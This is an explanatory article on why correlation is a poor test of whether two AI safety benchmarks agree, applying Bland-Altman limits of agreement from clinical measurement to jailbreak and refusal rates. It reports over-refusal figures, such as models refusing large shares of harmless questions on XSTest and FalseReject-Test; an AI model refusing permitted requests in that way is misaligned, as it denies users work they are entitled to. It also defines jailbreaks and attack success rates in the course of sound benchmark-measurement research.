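# Agreement versus correlation in comparing AI safety benchmarks

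## What it means for two safety benchmarks to agree

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how AI language models, the systems behind chatbots, behave when a request could lead to harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) note in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* that developers cite benchmark scores in the documents they publish with new models, that independent auditors use them when advising on release, and that regulatory frameworks such as the EU AI Act increasingly draw on them for risk assessment. With so many benchmarks, the same model often has several safety scores, and the people who use them have to work out whether they are consistent.

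Researchers commonly check whether two safety benchmarks agree by calculating the correlation between their scores, or how closely the scores rise and fall together across the models that both benchmarks cover. Clinical statisticians rejected this check for measuring instruments in the 1980s because two instruments can correlate almost perfectly and still give very different readings. *A Critical Review of Ultra-Short-Term Heart Rate Variability Norms Research* gives the example of a heart-rate method that always reads ten beats per minute too high but correlates perfectly with an accurate method.

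### From a request to a percentage

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to get past a model's safeguards and draw out what the model would normally refuse to provide. A jailbreak benchmark measures how often such attempts succeed, while a refusal benchmark measures how often a model declines requests. A high refusal rate is desirable when the requests are harmful, but refusing a harmless request is a mistake, which researchers call over-refusal.

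Both kinds of test follow the same steps. The benchmark supplies a set of prompts, the model responds to each one, a scorer gives each response a verdict or a grade, and averaging over the prompts gives one figure per model. The scorer is usually another language model with written instructions, but it can be a person or a simple rule that searches for set phrases. Maple and colleagues, for instance, gave eight openly available models 264 requests from eleven hazard categories, first in plain form and then rewritten as jailbreaks. They scored the responses with a group of language models that they had calibrated against human labels. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the jailbreaks.

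Four benchmarks show the range of designs:

- HarmBench, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, introduced, contains 510 harmful behaviours and serves to compare both attacks and defences.
- JailbreakBench, from Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, pairs 100 kinds of misuse with 100 harmless requests on the same topics.
- StrongREJECT has 313 forbidden prompts, and Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed its scorer to grade how useful an answer would be to the attacker.
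- XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, has 250 safe questions that merely sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast.

Jailbreak benchmarks usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests or attack attempts that the scorer counts as having drawn a harmful answer. A refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or wholly on this kind of measure, the proportion of responses that receive one of two possible labels.

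A model that refuses 30% of harmful requests can have an attack success rate below 70%, because some of the responses it does give may be useless. Souly and colleagues designed their scorer to account for this. It gives a refusal 0 and any other response the average of two ratings, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A rambling, empty answer therefore scores about the same as a refusal.

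Scoring choices can change a benchmark's results a great deal. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test built on biological research prompts, reports a refusal rate of 30.2% across its models when only direct and indirect refusals count. The rate for the same responses rises to 47.3% when partial answers and responses that did not address the request are included. In the XSTest results, an early version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%, so its over-refusal rate is either 38% or nearly 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count. Mazeika and colleagues found that under older phrase-matching scorers, changing only the permitted length of a response could change attack success rates by up to 30%.

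A benchmark score depends on the model, the prompt set, the scorer and the settings. Two benchmarks with similar names may use different prompt sets, scorers and settings.

### Correlation in words

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Each model has a deviation on each benchmark, which is its score minus the average score of all the models. The numerator of the correlation is the sum, over all models, of the product of the two deviations. The denominator is the square root of the product of two sums, the squared deviations on the first benchmark and the squared deviations on the second. The division cancels the scale of both benchmarks and gives a result between −1 and 1, where 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising line.

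Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores, so it depends only on order. If three models score 10, 20 and 30 on one benchmark and 20, 21 and 90 on another, the Spearman correlation is 1 because the order is identical, but the Pearson correlation is 0.87 because the points do not lie on a line.

Suppose three models have attack success rates of 10%, 20% and 30% on one benchmark, and double those rates, 20%, 40% and 60%, on a second. Their distances from the average are −10, 0 and 10 on the first benchmark and −20, 0 and 20 on the second. Multiplying each model's two distances and adding the products gives 400. The squared distances add up to 200 and 800, and the square root of 200 × 800 is also 400. Pearson correlation is 400 divided by 400, or 1. Spearman correlation is also 1 because both benchmarks rank the models in the same order. Yet attacks on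 the worst model succeed 30% of the time on the first benchmark and 60% of the time on the second.

If every answer that is not a refusal is halfway useful, a scorer that counts each one as a success will give exactly twice the score that the StrongREJECT scorer gives. *Cell Counting in Human Endobronchial Biopsies*, which compares two ways of counting cells in tissue, makes the general point that units of scale do not affect correlation, so two methods can correlate very strongly without being interchangeable.

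Two benchmarks can also agree closely when their scores are negatively correlated. For example, three very safe models might score 1%, 2% and 3% on one benchmark and 3%, 2% and 1% on another. The correlation is −1, the lowest possible, but no model's two scores differ by more than two percentage points.

### Four questions about the same scores

Two safety benchmarks can agree in four senses: one score can replace the other, both put the models in the same order, both lead to the same pass or fail decisions, or both reflect the same underlying property. Correlation shows whether the order is the same and gives partial evidence of a shared underlying property. The thesis to test against published comparisons is that researchers often report correlation as if it showed that one score can replace the other.

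The refusal rates in *FalseReject* (2025) show how much the answers can differ. The study scores eight models on five over-refusal tests using the same method, so the differences between columns come mainly from the prompts. Four of the five tests are enough here. All figures are percentages of requests refused, and lower is better.

| Model | XSTest | PHTest | OR-Bench | FalseReject-Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
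| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.20 | 25.60 | 8.50 | 58.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 17.60 | 39.80 | 23.10 | 84.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.80 | 11.60 | 3.50 | 48.10 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.20 | 6.30 | 0.70 | 18.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.80 | 6.50 | 2.70 | 22.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.60 | 5.80 | 4.30 | 31.51 |
| Command R+ | 10.40 | 6.20 | 1.50 | 19.55 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.20 | 10.20 | 5.30 | 42.46 |
| Average | 12.10 | 14.00 | 6.20 | 40.65 |

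A developer's safety team that has tracked its models on OR-Bench for years can switch to FalseReject-Test without breaking the series only if the new scores can stand in for the old ones. Scores on the two benchmarks are strongly correlated (Pearson 0.92, Spearman 0.93, calculated from the table), but they don't agree. The average refusal rate is about 6% on OR-Bench and 41% on FalseReject-Test, and the gap for a single model ranges from 18 percentage points (Mistral) to 61 (Claude 3.5 Haiku). Subtracting the average gap of 34 points from the FalseReject-Test scores does not help much, since it would give Mistral a refusal rate of minus 16%.

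The team needs to know how large the differences are, in percentage points. The limits of agreement, which are the mean difference plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, show how far individual models deviate from that mean. The team then has to compare those limits with the largest difference it would accept. A small mean difference is not enough by itself. The XSTest and PHTest averages are only two points apart, yet Claude 3.5 Haiku scores 22 points higher on PHTest and Llama 3.3 70B scores 10 points lower.

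Two benchmarks agree on order if they rank models the same way. A buyer choosing between models can ignore the level of the scores if the order is right, and some rankings are made for such buyers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks the safeguards of four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. A cost in dollars cannot replace a percentage score, but one can still check whether the two measures put the models in the same order.

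Spearman correlation is the right statistic here, and so is a simpler measure, the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order. *EvalBuilder* (2026), a study of benchmarks that language models construct, uses both. OR-Bench and FalseReject-Test agree on 26 of the 28 possible pairs and both rank Mistral first, so a buyer could use either benchmark. XSTest and PHTest agree much less, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.24. Llama 3.3 70B has the second-highest refusal rate on XSTest and the lowest on PHTest.

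*EvalBuilder* and some comparisons of safety benchmarks describe Spearman correlation as a measure of "agreement". *EvalBuilder* separately checks whether the new scores keep the scale of the old ones, but a reader who sees only the word "agreement" could easily take it to mean that the new benchmark can replace the old one.

For a regulator with a threshold, two benchmarks agree on a model when they both pass it or both fail it. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) sets pass marks of at least 95% refusals on questions a model must refuse and at most 5% on questions it must not refuse. If a regulator applied that 5% limit to the tests above, five of the eight models would pass on OR-Bench and none would pass on FalseReject-Test. The two tests would agree on three of the eight models, despite their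 correlation of 0.92.

The obvious statistic is the share of matching verdicts. Some verdicts match by chance, however, so Cohen's kappa subtracts the matches expected from the two pass rates alone. In this example, kappa is 0. *Performance of the Xpert HIV-1 Viral Load Assay* found both statistics among the measures used in clinical comparisons of HIV tests. The result always depends on where the limit is set. Scores of 30% and 60% are far apart, but their verdicts match under a 5% limit because both fail it.

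The effect of a change in scores also depends on the form of the rule. *AILuminate* (2025), a general safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives its top grade to systems with at most 0.1% of responses in violation, but sets the other four grades by the ratio of a system's violation rate to that of a reference. If every violation rate doubled, including the reference's, those ratios would stay the same and only the top grade would become harder to reach. Any limit set as a fixed percentage would also become harder to meet. The Chinese standard keeps its limit fixed even though it calls for providers to update their banks of test questions at least once a month.

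Researchers usually check that a new benchmark measures what it should by correlating its results with those of established tests. *League of LLMs* (2025), which has language models evaluate one another, reports Spearman correlations of 0.74 with a mathematics benchmark and 0.93 with a programming benchmark, and cites them as support for the reliability of its rankings. Correlation is fair evidence here because the claim is about rankings. If two tests of the same property did not correlate at all across a varied set of models, something would probably be wrong with one of them.

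The inference is much weaker in the other direction. Two benchmarks can correlate because both track a third property, and for safety tests an obvious candidate is models' general capability. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite earlier work by Ren and colleagues in which many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with it. A high correlation between two such benchmarks may provide little information about safety. One would also want to know that each correlates less well with tests of other properties.

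Whether two safety benchmarks agree is partly a conceptual question, so no single statistic can settle it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity and set two conditions for comparing two such rates. It must make sense to compare the underlying quantities, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its own quantity. Their example of breaking the first condition is a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another, a problem that enrolling more patients would not fix.

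They also imagine a study that defines a harmful response as one containing the word "hibiscus", which is precise but absurd. Two scorers that applied this definition to the same responses would produce identical scores, and those scores would correlate perfectly as long as they varied across models. Close agreement between scores therefore does not establish that either benchmark measures safety.

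## The peak flow meter study and the limits of agreement

The limits of agreement come from medicine. Around 1978, two British statisticians, Martin Bland and Douglas Altman, each noticed that doctors were using correlation to compare measuring methods. In *Agreed Statistics*, Bland and Altman (2012) recall that a cardiologist showed Bland a paper on two ways of measuring stroke volume, the blood that the heart pumps with each beat, and told him that something was wrong with it. The paper reported several pairs of readings from each of 20 patients. It found a significant correlation within only one patient and concluded that the methods did not agree. But if a patient's stroke volume stays constant, only the measurement errors can correlate, and chance would produce one significant result in 20 however well the methods agreed.

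Bland and Altman published an alternative to correlation in *The Statistician* in 1983, but medical researchers kept using correlation. Colleagues urged them to write a version for doctors with a worked example, which appeared in the *Lancet* as *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986). In it, they ask whether a new method agrees with an established one closely enough to replace it when the true value is unknown. Anyone comparing two safety scores for the same model faces much the same problem, because the model's true safety is also unknown.

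### Seventeen people and two meters

Peak expiratory flow rate is the fastest rate at which a person can blow air out, in litres per minute (l/min). Bland measured it in 17 colleagues and relatives, whom he chose to cover a wide range of rates. Each person blew twice into a Wright peak flow meter and twice into a smaller version, the mini Wright meter, in random order. The data illustrate the method and, according to the paper, are not evidence about the meters in general. The last two columns of the table below use only the first reading from each meter, and the difference is Wright minus mini.

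| Person | Wright, first | Wright, second | Mini, first | Mini, second | Difference | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 494 | 490 | 512 | 525 | −18 | 503.0 |
| 2 | 395 | 397 | 430 | 415 | −35 | 412.5 |
| 3 | 516 | 512 | 520 | 508 | −4 | 518.0 |
| 4 | 434 | 401 | 428 | 444 | 6 | 431.0 |
| 5 | 476 | 470 | 500 | 500 | −24 | 488.0 |
| 6 | 557 | 611 | 600 | 625 | −43 | 578.5 |
| 7 | 413 | 415 | 364 | 460 | 49 | 388.5 |
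| 8 | 442 | 431 | 380 | 390 | 62 | 411.0 |
| 9 | 650 | 638 | 658 | 642 | −8 | 654.0 |
| 10 | 433 | 429 | 445 | 432 | −12 | 439.0 |
| 11 | 417 | 420 | 432 | 420 | −15 | 424.5 |
| 12 | 656 | 633 | 626 | 605 | 30 | 641.0 |
| 13 | 267 | 275 | 260 | 227 | 7 | 263.5 |
| 14 | 478 | 492 | 477 | 467 | 1 | 477.5 |
| 15 | 178 | 165 | 259 | 268 | −81 | 218.5 |
| 16 | 423 | 372 | 350 | 370 | 73 | 386.5 |
| 17 | 427 | 421 | 451 | 443 | −24 | 439.0 |

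The correlation between the first readings is 0.94. To find the limits of agreement, start with the differences. They add up to −36, and dividing by 17 gives a mean difference, d, of −2.1 l/min. Next comes their standard deviation, s, which is the usual measure of spread. Subtract the mean difference from each difference, square the results and add them up, which gives about 24,044. Divide that by 16, one fewer than the number of people, and take the square root to get 38.8 l/min. The limits are then

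d ± 1.96s

because about 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. Bland and Altman rounded 1.96 to 2 and got limits of −79.7 and 75.5 l/min. (With 1.96 they would be −78.1 and 73.9.) So the mini meter may read about 80 l/min above the Wright meter or 76 below it. The paper's own sentence has these two directions the wrong way round, as person 15 shows: the Wright meter gave 178 and the mini 259.

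Whether a difference of 80 l/min is too much is a medical question. Bland and Altman suggest that a difference of 10 l/min would not affect a patient's treatment, while one of 100 l/min would probably rule the mini meter out. They recommend setting the tolerance in advance. They judged these limits unacceptable.

The calculation rests on two assumptions. The differences should roughly follow a normal distribution, although the readings themselves need not, and the mean and spread of the differences should be about the same for low and high readings. A histogram of the differences can be used to check the first assumption. To check the second, Bland and Altman drew a difference plot, with each person's mean reading on the horizontal axis, the difference on the vertical axis, and horizontal lines at the mean difference and the two limits. Sixteen of the 17 points fall inside the limits, person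 15 lies just outside, and the differences show no obvious trend as the mean reading increases.

The mean of the two readings goes on the horizontal axis because it is the best available estimate of the true value. Plotting the difference against just one meter's readings would create a false trend. With the Wright reading on that axis, a reading that is too high by chance moves the point right and also raises the Wright-minus-mini difference, so points on the right tend to sit higher. Bland and Altman (2003), in *Applying the Right Statistics*, showed this with 100 simulated pairs of readings, X and Y, of equal precision and no real trend. The difference Y − X had a correlation of −0.06 with the mean of the two, but −0.31 with X and 0.21 with Y, and the last two were statistically significant.

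### Five objections to correlation

Bland and Altman's basic objection to correlation is that points on any rising straight line have a correlation of 1, whereas two meters agree perfectly only if the points lie on the line of equality, where both readings are the same. The University of York's *Assessing Agreement Between Methods Of Clinical Measurement*, a set of teaching notes based on the 1986 paper, adds 100 l/min to every reading from the mini meter, and the correlation remains 0.94.

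Changing the scale doesn't affect the correlation either. Doctors estimate body fat by pinching a fold of skin with calipers, which measure two thicknesses of fat. Halving each reading gives a single thickness. The halved readings have a correlation of 1 with the originals, but a doctor couldn't mix the two sets in one patient's record.

The third objection is that correlation depends on how varied the subjects are, which matters a good deal for benchmarks. Among people with a flow below 500 l/min the correlation between the meters was 0.88, and among those above it was 0.90. Both are lower than the overall 0.94, but it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agree less well in each half than in the whole. The drop was much larger in the 2003 simulation, from 0.86 for all the subjects to about 0.6 in each half. The 20 patients in the stroke volume paper were the extreme case, with no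 variation in the true value. Similarly, a researcher who adds a few very unsafe models to a comparison of jailbreak benchmarks can raise the correlation without changing either benchmark.

Researchers often report a significance test alongside the correlation, and for the meters it gives p < 0.001. This result is irrelevant to agreement because it is only evidence that the two readings are related. As Bland and Altman point out, two methods designed to measure the same quantity are almost certain to be related.

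Finally, no level of correlation guarantees good agreement. The 1986 paper cites a comparison of two ways of estimating how long a baby has spent in the womb. The correlation was 0.85, yet babies that one method put at 35 weeks ranged from 34 to 39.5 weeks by the other. Another team compared the two types of flow meter and found a correlation of 0.992. When they connected the meters in series, so that both measured the same breath, the correlation rose to 0.996, which they called a material improvement. If a correlation of 0.99 can be materially improved, we need to revise what we usually count as a high correlation.

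### How precise the limits are

A different sample of 17 people would have produced different limits. The standard error, which is the typical sampling error of an estimate, is √(s²/n) for the mean difference and about √(3s²/n) for each limit, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of subjects. Each limit is the mean difference plus or minus about 2s, so its sampling variance has two parts. The mean difference contributes s²/n. The sampling variance of s is roughly s²/2n, and doubling s multiplies its variance by four, so that part contributes 2s²/n, for a total of about 3s²/n.

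For the meters the standard errors are 9.4 and 16.3 l/min. Multiplying by 2.12, the value from the t distribution for 17 people, gives these 95% confidence intervals:

| Quantity | Estimate (l/min) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | −2.1 | −22.0 to 17.8 |
| Lower limit | −79.7 | −114.3 to −45.1 |
| Upper limit | 75.5 | 40.9 to 110.1 |

Even if the true limits were at the favourable ends of their intervals, about −45 and 41, the meters would still differ by far more than 10 l/min. The small sample doesn't change the conclusion here, but it might in a closer case, or with only a handful of models. Bland and Altman regret that researchers seldom quote these intervals. The *Lancet* nearly published the original paper without them, because its deputy editor cut the paragraph to save space and Bland had to ask for it back.

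The 1986 paper also has an example of good agreement. Pulse oximetry was then a new way to measure blood oxygen without a needle, and Bland and Altman compared it with an established oxygen saturation monitor. The oximeter read lower by 0.42 percentage points on average, with a confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.70, and the limits of agreement were −2.0 and 2.8 points. They concluded that the oximeter could replace the older monitor.

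The two examples show why a test of the mean difference can't establish whether two methods agree. The oximeter's mean difference is statistically significant and the flow meters' is not, so a researcher who relied only on that test would wrongly accept the mini meter and wrongly reject the oximeter.

### When differences grow with the reading

Fixed limits are misleading if the differences grow with the readings. Bland and Altman found this pattern in two ultrasound measurements of how fast the heart muscle shortens. A single pair of limits would be too wide when the muscle shortens slowly and too narrow when it shortens quickly.

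Their remedy is to take the logarithm of every reading and calculate the limits from the logs. A difference between two logs is the log of a ratio, so converting the limits back gives ratios. The base-10 log limits for the heart data were −0.098 and 0.106. Converted back, they mean that for about 95% of patients, one measurement would be between 0.80 and 1.27 times the other. The *Lancet* first printed different log values because the authors had mixed up natural and base-10 logs.

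Taking logs helps, for example, when one benchmark reports exactly double the attack success rate of another for every model. The differences in percentage points vary from model to model, but the differences on the log scale are all the same, and both limits of agreement convert back to a ratio of 2. However, logs don't always work with percentages, because a score of 0% has no logarithm.

Bland and Altman's 1999 paper in *Statistical Methods in Medical Research* added a more flexible method, which lets both the mean difference and the spread change with the size of the reading. MedCalc's *Bland–Altman Plot*, a guide from a maker of statistics software, gives the steps. First fit a straight line to the differences against the means, b₀ + b₁A, where A is the mean of the two readings. Then take the distances of the points from that line, ignoring their signs, and fit a second line to those,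 c₀ + c₁A. The limits at any value of A are

b₀ + b₁A ± 2.46(c₀ + c₁A)

The multiplier is 2.46 instead of 1.96 because the average distance from the mean in a normal distribution is about 0.8 of a standard deviation. For data with outliers, the same 1999 paper gives limits that do not assume a normal distribution.

### Repeatability as a ceiling

Two methods cannot agree closely if either gives widely varying readings on the same subject. Bland and Altman therefore recommended using each method twice on every subject. The repeatability coefficient is 1.96 (or roughly 2) times the standard deviation of the differences between repeat readings, and about 5% of repeat pairs should differ by more than this. Since the average difference between repeats should be zero, the standard deviation is the square root of the mean squared difference. For the mini meter, the squared differences add up to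 13,479, so the standard deviation is 28.2 l/min and the coefficient is 56.4 l/min. The Wright meter was more repeatable, with a coefficient of 43.2 l/min.

Person 7's two readings on the mini meter, 364 and 460, account for about two thirds of that meter's total squared difference between repeat readings. Bland and Altman suspected a technical fault but kept both readings in the analysis.

In *To have value, comparisons of high-throughput phenotyping methods need statistical tests*, McGrath, Siebers and colleagues (2024) use these data to attack the whole approach. They argue that the limits are wide only because both meters have poor repeatability, and that Bland and Altman were wrong to reject the mini meter. They compared the variances of the repeat readings, found no significant difference (p = 0.28), and concluded that the mini meter was equally precise and an equivalent replacement.

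The data don't fully support the conclusion. The mini meter's repeat variance is about 1.7 times the Wright meter's, but with 17 pairs of readings the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.6 to 4.5. Poor repeatability also doesn't explain most of the disagreement. Based on the repeat readings, random error alone would produce limits of about ±50 l/min around the mean difference, but the actual limits are ±78. Random error therefore accounts for roughly 42% of the variance in the differences between the meters. Person 15's readings show another source of disagreement. They were 178 and 165 on the Wright meter, and 259 and 268 on the mini meter. Each meter gave similar readings both times, but the two meters differed by about 80 to 100 l/min for this person. Statisticians call this an interaction between subject and method, and a benchmark that gives particular models unusually low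 scores produces the same pattern.

McGrath and colleagues give a better example from their own field data. Five people measured the height of sorghum plots with a tape measure, and the researchers ran a laser scanner through the same plots five times. The limits of agreement were −0.40 and 0.36 metres, well outside the tolerance of 0.18 metres. But the scanner's mean reading did not differ detectably from the tape's, and its repeat readings varied less in most plots. A researcher who had only the limits would have rejected the scanner, even though it was the better instrument.

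Bland and Altman had warned of this problem in 1986, noting that even a perfect new method will not agree with the old one if the old one is more variable. Limits of agreement show whether two readings are interchangeable, but when they are not, researchers need repeat readings to find out which method is at fault. The 2003 paper calls it unfortunate that few researchers collect them. Collecting them for safety benchmarks would mean running the same model through each test at least twice.

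Averaging repeated readings before comparing methods removes some of the random error in a single reading, so the standard deviation of the differences needs to be corrected. For the peak flow meters, it drops from 38.8 to 33.2 when each person's two readings are averaged. With two readings per method, the corrected value is √(s_D² + s₁²/4 + s₂²/4), where s_D is the standard deviation of the differences between averages and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the differences between repeats for each method. This gives 37.7, close to the original 38.8.

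### Single-number alternatives

Limits of agreement give two numbers in the units of the measurement. Many researchers prefer one number between 0 and 1, and the statistician Lawrence Lin proposed the best-known candidate in 1989. His concordance correlation coefficient is

ρ_c = 2s₁₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average readings of the two methods, s₁² and s₂² are their variances, and s₁₂ is their covariance, the average product of each subject's two deviations. (All three divide by n.) It equals the Pearson correlation when the two methods have the same average and the same variance, and is closer to zero otherwise. Only points on the line of equality give a value of 1.

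The concordance coefficient deals with Bland and Altman's first two objections. Adding 100 l/min to every mini reading lowers it from 0.94 to 0.66. For the refusal rates on OR-Bench and FalseReject-Test, the concordance coefficient is only about 0.16, although the Pearson correlation is 0.92. But for the original flow meter readings, both coefficients are 0.94 because the two meters have nearly equal averages and variances. A reader who saw only that figure would not know that the meters can differ by 80 l/min.

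The intraclass correlation has a similar weakness. In its simplest form it is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between subjects:

ICC = between-subject variance / (between-subject variance + within-subject variance)

For the first readings from the two meters, the between-person variance is about 12,430 and the within-person variance about 710, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0.95. If people's flow rates were half as spread out but the meters disagreed by just as much, the between-person variance would fall to about 3,110 and the coefficient to 0.81, but the limits of agreement would not change. Lin's coefficient depends on the range of subjects in the same way, so neither coefficient is comparable between a study of eight similar models and a study of eight very different ones.

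The intraclass correlation also has several versions. Some count a constant difference between methods as disagreement and others ignore it, so a coefficient reported without its version is hard to interpret.

Methodologists differ on how to classify these coefficients. *Availability and performance of image/video-based vital signs monitoring methods*, a protocol for a systematic review, lists both with limits of agreement among the methods it rates most highly. Brousseau and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of statistical methods for the analysis of method comparison*, classify the intraclass correlation as a measure of reliability and point out that high reliability can coexist with poor agreement, as it does in the peak flow meter data. Either coefficient is a reasonable supplement to limits of agreement, but neither can be compared with a tolerance in litres per minute or percentage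 points.

### Fitting a line instead

Another approach is to fit a line to the two sets of readings and check whether it matches the line of equality, which has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Ordinary regression is unsuitable for this because it assumes the readings on the horizontal axis have no error, and random error in those readings flattens the line. In the 2003 simulation, where the two methods differed only by random error, the slope was 0.84 when Bland and Altman predicted Y from X and 0.89 when they predicted X from Y, both significantly below 1.

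This has misled researchers. Bland and Altman cite a study of body fat that found a slope of 0.85 and an intercept of 3.30. They also cite a later paper that took this as proof that a scanner underestimated fat in the leanest women and overestimated it in the fattest. But random error alone would produce a slope below 1 and an intercept above 0.

Deming regression allows for error in both methods. The user has to supply λ, the ratio of the error variance of the vertical method to that of the horizontal one, ideally from repeat readings. The slope is then

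b = [S_yy − λS_xx + √((S_yy − λS_xx)² + 4λS_xy²)] / 2S_xy

where S_xx and S_yy are the sums of squared deviations for the two methods and S_xy is the sum of the products of the deviations. Passing–Bablok regression avoids formulas for the errors and is less sensitive to outliers. It draws a line through every pair of points, 136 lines for 17 people, and takes the median of their slopes, with an adjustment that makes the result the same whichever method is on the horizontal axis.

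Both are good ways to detect a constant or proportional difference, but they are much less informative about individual readings. With equal error variances, Deming regression of the mini readings on the Wright readings gives a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 15 l/min, so the fitted line is close to the line of equality across the whole range. The points still scatter around the fitted line by up to about 80 l/min.

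Regression works better when the two methods use different units, such as a jailbreak cost in dollars and an attack success rate. Bland and Altman recommend predicting the old method's reading from the new one and calculating a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the old reading would probably fall. If that interval is narrow enough for the purpose, the new method can replace the old one. In their simulation, the interval extended about 2.85 units on either side of the prediction, almost the same as the limits of agreement.

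### Disputes over the difference plot

By 2012 the method was standard. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* (Zaki, Bulgiba and colleagues, 2012) found it in 85% of the agreement studies reviewed. But researchers did not always use it correctly. Bland and Altman complain that many researchers treat the plot as the whole analysis, when it is only a check on the assumptions behind the limits. One imaging study cited their method but reported correlation coefficients and no limits.

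The most persistent criticism concerns trends in the plot. Hopkins (2004), in *Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses*, pointed out that the points can slope even when neither method has a proportional difference. The covariance between the difference and the mean is half the difference between the two methods' variances, so the points will slope if one method has more random error.

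Hopkins gives an example in which the true values have a standard deviation of 5 and the two methods have random errors of 1 and 2. The false slope is then only about 0.06. Over a range of 20 units, which covers nearly all the subjects, the average difference would drift by about 1.1 units, while the limits of agreement are about 4.4 units on either side of zero. The criticism is correct, but the effect is small with errors of this size.

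The effect is larger in Hopkins's main simulation, in which a manufacturer calibrates an instrument by regression against a trusted standard. Regression predictions vary less than the values they predict, so the instrument reads low for high values and high for low ones. The difference plot had a slope of 0.19, but a regression of the standard on the instrument had a slope of 1.03 and showed no sign of a fault. Hopkins concluded that researchers should abandon the plot in favour of regression.

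Bland and Altman replied with Mansournia, Waters and colleagues (2021) in *Bland-Altman methods for comparing methods of measurement and response to criticisms*. They argue that Hopkins applied the method to a different question, whether a prediction model is valid, and that he used ordinary regression despite error in the predictor. The first point is persuasive, because a calibrated instrument can give the best possible prediction of the standard and still not be interchangeable with it. But Hopkins is right to warn against reading a sloping plot as proof of faulty calibration.

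A second dispute is about what to plot on the horizontal axis when one method is a trusted reference. Krouwer (2008) argued in *Why Bland-Altman plots should use X, not (Y+X)/2* for plotting the reference instead of the mean of the two methods. Mansournia and colleagues reply that he generalised from a very narrow and somewhat unrealistic situation.

It is sometimes realistic, though. Taffé, Zuppinger and colleagues (2022), in *The Bland-Altman method should not be used when one of the two*, studied a phone app that estimates the calories in a meal from a photograph. They compared its estimates with those of a dietician who weighed the food on a precise scale and would get almost the same answer every time. A line fitted to the usual difference plot was nearly flat at zero, which suggested that the app was accurate at every level. Plotting the differences against the dietician's values instead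 showed that the app overestimated meals below about 200 kilocalories and underestimated larger ones.

Their simulation confirms that the second plot is the right one in such a case. They set a constant difference of 7 units and a slope of 0.75 between the method and the true value. The standard plot with a fitted line estimated these as −2.2 and 0.99, as if there were no proportional difference. Regression on the precise method estimated them as 5.4 and 0.79, with confidence intervals that included the values they had set.

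Both sides can be right, depending on how much random error the reference method, X, has. If neither method has a proportional difference, plotting Y − X against X creates a false slope equal to minus the share of X's variance that is random error. When real variation is 100 times the error variance, the threshold that Taffé and colleagues suggest, the false slope is only −0.01, and the differences should be plotted against the reference. When real variation is only twice the error variance, the false slope is −0.33, and plotting against the mean is safer. Two jailbreak benchmarks will usually be nearer the second case, since neither is a precise reference.

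Taffé and colleagues also list equal precision of the two methods as an assumption of the limits of agreement. Equal precision matters for interpreting a slope in the plot, but the limits themselves need only a stable mean and spread of the differences. If those hold, the choice of horizontal axis does not change the limits.

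## Applying limits of agreement to attack success and refusal rates

The clinical method can be used to compare two safety benchmarks, with models in place of the patients and the benchmarks in place of the two meters. The arithmetic is the same, but safety scores are percentages, which cause some problems that measurements in litres per minute do not.

### Eight invented models

The table gives invented attack success rates, in percent, for eight models on two jailbreak benchmarks, A and B.

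| Model | A | B | A − B | Mean | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 8.0 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 20 | 9 | 11 | 14.5 | 2.22 |
| 4 | 30 | 16 | 14 | 23.0 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 40 | 19 | 21 | 29.5 | 2.11 |
| 6 | 50 | 26 | 24 | 38.0 | 1.92 |
| 7 | 70 | 34 | 36 | 52.0 | 2.06 |
| 8 | 90 | 46 | 44 | 68.0 | 1.96 |

The Spearman correlation is 1.0 and the Pearson correlation is 0.998, so reporting only correlations would make A and B look like nearly the same test. But Lin's concordance coefficient is 0.57. The mean difference is 19.6 percentage points and the standard deviation of the differences is 14.7, so the limits of agreement are −9.2 and 48.4.

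Those limits describe the data badly. The lower one implies that B will sometimes be nine points higher than A, although A was higher for all eight models. The differences also grow steadily with the mean, from 3 points for the safest model to 44 for the least safe. Limits calculated on the log scale put A at between 1.6 and 2.6 times B, with a typical ratio of 2.0. The highest and lowest ratios come from the two safest models, where one percentage point changes the ratio a lot. Bland and Altman's regression method fits better still, with a difference of about 0.2 plus 0.66 times the mean, give or take 3 points.

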